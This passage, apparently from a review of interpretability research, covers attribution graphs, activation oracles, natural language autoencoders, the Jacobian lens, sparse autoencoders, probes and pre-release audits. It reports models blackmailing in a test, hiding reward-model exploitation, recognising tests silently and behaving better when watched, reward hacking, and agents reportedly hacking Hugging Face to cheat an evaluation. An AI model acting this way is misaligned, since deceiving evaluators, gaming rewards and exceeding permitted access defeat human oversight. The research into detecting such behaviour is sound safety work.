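Latents that look alike can affect a model's answers differently. A preliminary note from Anthropic, published in May 2026, describes two latents that are active on the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

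The two latents had different effects because they were connected to different later latents. The one that changed the answer led to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. This suggested a new test, asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second latent now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

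Anthropic's researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents in which only one changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, Claude averaged 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each latent most. Adding the words that each latent promoted directly made almost no difference (0.446). Also adding the later connections improved the average to 0.355. So with the standard evidence behind a label, Claude was hardly better than guessing at picking the latent that mattered, although the researchers had chosen groups that were hard to tell apart.

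The same problem arose with desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Several latents looked relevant, but only one made the model blackmail instead of refusing when its activation was increased. That latent's connections suggested that it represented acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents for discussing it.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps such connections for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To do this, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million latents. They added error nodes to make up the difference between its output and the original neurons' output on the prompt, and copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information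 moves between tokens.

In the resulting graph, each node is an active latent and each arrow is the effect of one latent on another. The researchers removed nodes and arrows that had little influence on the answer, then grouped latents with similar meanings by hand.

The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the simplified graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes saying a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" groups activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path to the answer, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

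The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

They then suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for a separate step that identifies the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why activating the California latents produces "Sacramento".

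The method has several limits, most of which Lindsey and colleagues state themselves:

- It gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.
- Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and important steps may be hidden in them.
- The copied attention patterns leave out why the model moved information from one token to another.
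- Some agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds earlier layers at the values the researchers chose. Changes in the model's answer are more convincing.

### When several explanations fit

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. In a neuroscience example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The first result alone would suggest that the region is essential for singing, but the two together fit better with the idea that sudden silencing disturbs other regions that produce the song.

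Joshi and colleagues generalise the argument. An experiment rules out only the explanations that predict a different result from the one observed. The rest form an equivalence class, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one over another. For example, if editing a component changes a behaviour, the component may be the main mechanism, one of several that can each produce the behaviour, or something that merely affects the real mechanism.

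A review of 186 claims in 50 papers found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the method supported. The review cautions that this may partly reflect the field's unsettled vocabulary, since a word like "encodes" can suggest a causal role that the researchers who used it didn't intend.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows how many explanations can fit the same network equally well. Its experiments used networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, single circuits had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests. Nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large language model, so it's unclear how common the problem is there.

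A pragmatic response requires only that an explanation predict and control behaviour. If suppressing a latent reliably stops blackmail, it may not matter whether "desperation" is exactly the right name for it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested cases does not guarantee success on others, and that safety depends on knowing when a method will stop working. Barez and colleagues warn that steering that works on one model and task may fail on another.

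The best reply, based on suggestions in both papers, is that researchers need to eliminate only the alternatives that would lead to a different decision. Joshi and colleagues note that steering may require only the right group of related dimensions, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Researchers can then choose an experiment whose result would depend on which explanation is correct.

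Several experiments above work this way. The labels "coffee" and "coff" predict the same activations in a text about cafés but different ones in a text about a funeral, where "coff" also matches "coffin". The hex-code question separated two meanings of "green", and swapping Texas for California separated two-step reasoning from a memorised answer.

The "desperate" direction would benefit from a similar test. "Urgent" and "bankrupt" are among the words it promotes most, so part of its effect might come from time pressure rather than desperation. A scenario with a tight deadline but nothing to lose would help separate the two. This approach still depends on somebody thinking of the alternative explanation, and experiments can't rule out an explanation that predicts the same results in every case tested.

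## Translating activations into sentences

A dictionary fixes its list of candidate features before anyone looks at a particular activation, and someone then has to label each feature. In several newer methods, researchers skip the list and pass the activation to a language model, which describes it in words.

### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. To use such an oracle, a researcher runs the original model on some text and saves activations from one layer. The oracle's prompt contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own computation, a program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's activation h at the matching placeholder:

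h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The formula rescales v to that length, so activations from any layer have the same relative strength.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were questions about which tokens came just before or after the saved activations. Training took only about 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters.

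One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals. The word was not in the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model altered this way. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

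*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a correct answer can still mislead, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. The answer would then show only that the activation preserves the text, and the original model might never have worked the answer out. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names.

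### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall plan as a sparse autoencoder, but its code is a piece of English text:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it.
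2. The reconstructor, a second copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a rebuilt activation.
3. Training compares the rebuilt activation with the original and adjusts both copies to reduce the difference.

If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the quantity to reduce is:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

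The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is a series of separate word choices, and the error gives no direct signal about how to adjust them, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. Suppose three descriptions of the same activation give errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.4, so training makes the second description more likely, the first less likely, and leaves the third about as likely as before.

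The loss doesn't require readable text, and untrained copies produced nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They first trained both copies on these guesses, then added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the verbalizer's text close to the style of the guesses. Explained variance, the measure also used for dictionaries, was typically 0.3–0.4 after the training on guesses. It reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

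The descriptions also became more informative on five tasks with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. To check whether the two copies relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only a little worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

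### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. An oracle would have been less useful because nobody knew what to ask.

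In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and reused it. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the earlier answer influenced the response more than the tool's result did.

The audit also looked for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. In a simulated blackmail scenario, one description read in part "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, descriptions showed signs of such awareness in 16% of tests for destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a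 coding benchmark. They did so in fewer than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this recognition. Steering towards or away from test awareness moved the NLA measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts gave equal or lower readings on all eleven tests. But the measure is crude, because it samples 50 tokens from a transcript and counts the whole transcript as aware if any one description indicates test awareness. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than what the model had openly expressed.

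The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones and rebuilt an activation from each version. Steering the model with the difference between the two activations made it rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

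The strongest evidence of practical value comes from a test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. AI auditors with NLAs but no access to the training data identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about the reward model.

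### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

NLA descriptions contain many made-up claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives Anthropic's accuracy figures for Opus 4.6: 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about people or other named things, and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for recurring themes, and they give more weight to claims that appear at several nearby tokens. The figures cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model is doing.

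Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training score cannot fill this gap. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the rest of the description with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if it moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

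*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims fitted the text, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's.

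Even Claude's false guesses almost always quoted the final token correctly, which may explain why the second NLA did so well. A third NLA, which started from only the paragraph about the final token, explained 67% of the variance. In a separate test, Claude's guesses all ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence from the descriptions within 100 rounds. So training can remove words that carry no information about the activation while keeping false claims that carry some.

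These experiments used a small model and limited data, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. But its explained variance was 0.61, lower than that of the inaccurate NLAs for Qwen, so explained variance is a poor guide to accuracy. Independent checks can make up for this when they exist, as they did with the faulty Russian training data. Šekrst and Geld's most serious objection is that there may be no independent check on a production model's hidden aims, which is where people most want the method to work.

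### Whether the descriptions help predict behaviour

A description that explains a behaviour should help someone predict what would change it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on naturally occurring behaviour. An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

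The predictor did no better with access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that changed behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the NLA text in only 0.6% of cases. Predictors could not intervene on the model, so the test does not show whether NLAs are useful for suggesting experiments.

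*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more encouraging results on a different task. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions can therefore reveal information in the activations that the model's direct answers do not reliably reflect.

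Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding that reward only for the last 50 rounds made them substantially more accurate.

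It remains hard to verify whether a model has recognised a test when it doesn't say so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the sign § to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each conversation. Activation oracles, the Jacobian lens (described next) and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) all failed to predict the sign reliably. Donnelly and colleagues built these tools on the original model, so changes from the extra training may explain some of the failure. They did not test NLAs.

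### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words and needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it to find what a model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. It starts from a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the last layer would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables:

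J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the chosen layer's activation at token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at token t′, which is either t or a later token. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

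Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency from how a model uses an activation in one context. If a small push in some direction raises the score for "rabbit" by 3, 2 and 1 in three contexts, the average effect is 2. If the push raises the score by 2 in half the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is zero, so the lens misses the effect even though it occurs in every context.

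When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Each entry in the basic version is a single token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and concluded that its predictions extend only a short way ahead and involve few concepts.

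Independent assessments are mixed. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, the reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives and to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which applies the output step directly to an earlier activation. The Jacobian lens performed worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. These are small, old models, so the result does not refute the findings on Claude, but the lens's advantage evidently depends on the model.

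In October 2026, Anthropic published a refinement called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, including positions whose Jacobians are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, but it still applies one fixed linear formula at each layer.

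### Sentences compared with a dictionary

| Method | A reading consists of | How the reading is produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | active latents and their labels | a simple formula, plus labels written separately |
| Activation oracle | an answer to a chosen question | a language model |
| Natural language autoencoder | a short free description | a language model |
| Jacobian lens | a ranked list of tokens | a fixed linear formula and the model's output step |

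A sentence can express relations that readers would have to infer from a list of latents, such as "the user is writing in English but is really Russian". It can also name something too rare to have its own latent. For example, the NLA found the hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 without training on the documents that described it.

An NLA's descriptions are harder to check than a latent's label, though. A latent keeps the same direction and label on every input, so a researcher can check the label against hundreds of passages, count its errors and switch the latent off to test its effect. An NLA writes a new description each time, and nobody can trace a given phrase to a specific part of the activation. The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not contain. Researchers can run a causal test by editing a description and steering the model with the activation rebuilt from it, but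 a rebuilt activation differs from the original even before the edit.

Compute also limits how much anyone can check. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders take far less compute to run because they don't generate text.

### The need for language

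All these methods need a model that can use language. The oracle and both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, and the Jacobian lens gives its readings in that model's vocabulary. Even with a capable language model, the verbalizer may be unable to put some of the information in an activation into words.

The small film recommender has no vocabulary and only one output, so the Jacobian lens could show only how an activation tends to raise or lower the predicted chance that a user finishes a film. An NLA would need a separate language model trained to read the recommender's activations, and a first set of descriptions to train it on. Claude could guess at those descriptions for a language model by reading the text, but for a recommender it would have to work from viewing histories and film data, and reinforcement learning might not correct its mistakes. Recommenders built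 on language models avoid part of this difficulty.

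## What has been achieved on large language models in use

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, but the companies that sell language models want to monitor, audit and debug much larger ones. Scaling interpretability to those models depends on whether researchers can run a method on them at all, what it costs, how much of the computation it covers, and whether it does any job better than a simpler tool. By mid-2024 two companies had built dictionaries for their commercial models. Interpretability methods did less well in comparisons with simpler tools, and those results contributed to a change of strategy at Google DeepMind.

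### Dictionaries for commercial models

| Model | Year | Dictionaries | Reported coverage or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2024 | three for one layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents | at least 65% of variance explained |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2024 | the largest had 16 million latents, for one layer | predictions equal to those of a model trained with 10% of the compute |
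| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2024 | over 400, with more than 30 million latents in total | about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter model |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 2025 | dictionaries and transcoders for models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters | about 110 petabytes of storage |

Anthropic studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to it in images. One latent tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held that latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude generated text identifying itself as the bridge. *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on this work, notes that the error fell with more training compute along the same kind of smooth curve that language models follow.

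OpenAI's researchers trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The two Gemma collections, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, are public, so researchers outside Google can study many layers without training their own dictionaries. In 2025 Goodfire released two dictionaries for a larger open model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Studying neurons directly does not require training a second network, and Cammarata writes that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters.

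### Computing and storage

Storage costs are high because researchers usually save the activations before training on them. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the activation at one point in the network is a list of 5,376 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 11 terabytes. Saving one activation per token from each of the model's 62 layers takes about 670 terabytes, and also saving the inputs and outputs of the blocks inside each layer takes several times more.

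The dictionaries are also large. Each latent has 5,376 encoder weights and 5,376 decoder weights, so a dictionary of a million latents for one layer of this model has about 10.8 billion weights, or 40% as many as the model. Encoding one token takes 5.4 billion multiplications, about a fifth of the computation needed to run the whole model on it. Together, the networks in Gemma Scope 2 have over a trillion weights, more than 20 times as many as the five Gemma 3 models they cover.

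The latents also need labels. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024, writing and testing labels for 34 million latents would cost about $207,000. That is small compared with the cost of training a commercial model, and a company pays it only once per dictionary. *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports, among other advantages, that looking up a new concept is fast and cheap once the dictionary exists.

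All of these figures are for incomplete lists of features. Anthropic estimated that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its 2024 methods would take far more compute than training the model did. OpenAI thought a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents.

### How much the dictionaries miss

About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, which left around 12 million in use. In the smallest dictionary, about 2% were dead. The extra latents represented rarer concepts, but many concepts still had no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

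The researchers checked lists of concepts, such as chemical elements and cities, and found that whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared. The chance passed 50% when a concept appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N was the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and a safety team might care a great deal about a concept that rare.

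Explained variance of 65% describes how closely the dictionary rebuilds the model's activations. The part it fails to rebuild may matter more or less to the model's predictions than its size suggests, so the latents may not account for 65% of what the model does. OpenAI measured the effect on predictions directly. When rebuilt activations replaced the real ones at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Such a model is still capable, so the dictionary preserved a lot, but it lost the improvement that came from the other nine-tenths of the compute.

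Both figures are for one layer. Replacing every MLP block compounds the errors, as it did with the cross-layer transcoder described earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out Google DeepMind's new strategy, Neel Nanda and colleagues write that the error of dictionary learning "shows no signs of going away".

### Detecting a known concept

Low coverage would matter less if dictionaries were the best tool for particular jobs. One such job is detecting a concept that somebody can already name, and the usual rival is a linear probe. Its score for an activation a is:

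score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The formula is the same as the first step in computing a single latent. However, the labels determine what the probe detects, whereas a latent's direction comes from learning to rebuild activations in general.

Google DeepMind's team expected dictionaries to do better than probes on unfamiliar inputs. A probe can use anything that separates its training examples, including accidental differences such as length, while a classifier restricted to a few readable latents should rely on the concept itself and so transfer better. The team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by training classifiers to detect harmful intent in user requests. The hardest test set contained jailbreaks unlike anything in the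 training data.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using the single best latent could not fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse than the probe on the jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

As a control, the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, so that it could combine all the latents freely. It still did much worse on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded some information about harmful intent that no choice of latents could recover.

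*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 classification datasets, because a result on a single task could be due to chance. The researchers concentrated on conditions where they thought dictionaries might help: few labelled examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they used held-out examples to choose the best of several standard classifiers, then repeated the choice with dictionary-based classifiers added to the options. If dictionaries offered something the standard methods lacked, the larger set of options should have led to better results. Dictionary-based classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them produced no consistent improvement.

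Anthropic compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on raw activations for detecting bioweapons-related text. The classifiers trained on latents had advantages in a few situations but were much more complicated to use. Anthropic described raw activations as a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when performance matters most.

### Steering compared with prompting

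The other common use is changing a model's behaviour, where the simplest alternative is to ask for the change in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so steering strong enough to turn the text into gibberish scored zero.

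| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Part of the dictionary's problem was finding the right latent. The test took each concept from a latent's label and then used that latent, so a wrong label led to a poor score. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the latent instead, detection rose to about 0.92. This nearly closed the gap but gave up the dictionary's main attraction, that it needs no labelled examples.

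Choosing latents differently also improves steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that scores rose two- to threefold when they kept only latents with a clear effect on the output. As with the coffee latents described earlier, the text that activates a latent doesn't reliably show what effect the latent has. The *AxBench* figures therefore partly reflect bad labels, and better selection makes dictionaries competitive with some trained steering methods. In the original test, prompting still scored far higher than steering with a single latent.

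Prompting works only if the model responds to the prompt as intended, a limitation this test does not capture. For example, a developer cannot reliably get a model to treat a test as real by telling it that the test is real. Editing activations does not depend on the model's response to such a prompt, which proved useful in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described below.

### Neurons as ready-made detectors

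Dictionaries, probes and most steering methods need training. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons could do the same jobs without training. For each concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions, and the words the Jacobian lens gave for their output.

On open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the pattern from the dictionary studies, in which classifiers trained on good labels also did better. When Shone and Dunlap steered models with the vectors that the neurons add to the residual stream, this worked about as well as trained methods. Using neurons also requires no dictionary to be trained or stored.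 A developer who has just noticed a new kind of misuse could monitor a few neurons until labelled examples are available.

Neurons also helped researchers work out what further training had changed. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in altered models with the same neurons in the originals. Some of the altered models had a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The altered behaviour reused functions that the neurons already had, which helped an auditor find it from the weights.

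They then examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor. Such a method would pass a test of the model's answers, so in this case looking inside the model changes the conclusion about whether it is safe to release.

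### Finding what nobody thought to label

The best defence of dictionaries is that the comparisons above tested them on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, which nobody collects for a problem they don't suspect, but a dictionary can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that this distinction explains why dictionaries have produced both impressive discoveries and poor benchmark results.

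Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team at Google DeepMind. He calls dictionaries "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers did not expect, but says they perform worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known in advance. Dictionaries helped in this way even in the team's own failed experiment, where the latents chosen by its classifiers quickly revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers then removed those differences from the data.

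Nanda and colleagues give further examples in their strategy statement. Researchers used dictionaries to discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing, and that it plans ahead without stating this in its output. Dictionaries also helped auditors find a goal that researchers had planted in a model.

Discovery is harder to score than detection because nobody can count the surprising facts a dictionary failed to reveal, and the published examples are mostly successes. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought that dictionaries were good at spotting faulty labels and misleading patterns in data, but then got similar results with simpler tools. Auditors who used natural language autoencoders also identified a hidden motive more often than auditors who used dictionaries. The remaining advantage of dictionaries over the descriptions these autoencoders produce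 is that a researcher can test the same latent on thousands of inputs.

### Monitors in production

Probes are the best-documented use of internal readings in commercial products. They suit this use because they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, and a probe can score one with only a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for a separate language model that reads the conversation.

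*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. The researchers developed and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes trained on short examples failed on long inputs. A common design averages the scores of all the tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. A new design avoids this by taking maximum values. The probes also needed varied training data to cope with long conversations and jailbreaks.

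The researchers got the best balance of accuracy and compute by combining probes with a language model that checks the doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. For example, if the second classifier adds 25% to the compute for an exchange, and a probe that needs almost none sends it only 4% of exchanges, the average added compute falls to 1%. Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with running its full classifier on everything, and says the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

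Researchers are now building probes for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's probes read this signal efficiently enough to work in real time. Goodfire gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

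A monitor only requires the weakest of the four claims to be true, that a quantity tracks something nameable. If a signal reliably accompanies cheating, an alarm based on it works whether or not the signal causes the cheating. But a probe that relies only on a correlation can fail without warning when the model or the traffic changes, so the company has to keep testing it on new cases.

### Audits before release

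When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two prompts, one stating that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

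This is probably the clearest case of interpretability changing what a company knew about a model before release. Without it, the 0% misbehaviour rate would have looked like a great improvement. But the 8% rate measured after the edit is not necessarily the true rate in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher, because the edit only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because the edit may have damaged the model in other ways and so caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues describe separating these possibilities as a core difficulty of such work. One check is to push the model equally far in random directions, because general damage should then raise the rate too.

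The method that worked was one of the simplest available. Nanda and colleagues point out that dictionaries did not beat it, although researchers had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. Dictionaries did help with the diagnosis, by showing that latents for fake or suspicious content had become more active during the model's training.

Anthropic still uses dictionaries in its audits. According to Anthropic, its researchers typically start with transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the important latents active in them. They then use those latents as probes on other transcripts, or trace their causes in an attribution graph. Many latents are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers narrowed the list by comparing contrasting prompts, and also used natural language autoencoders.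 The turn-averaged dictionaries described earlier are also meant to make the work manageable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, rated the averaged latents as the more complete description of a conversation turn 77% of the time.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

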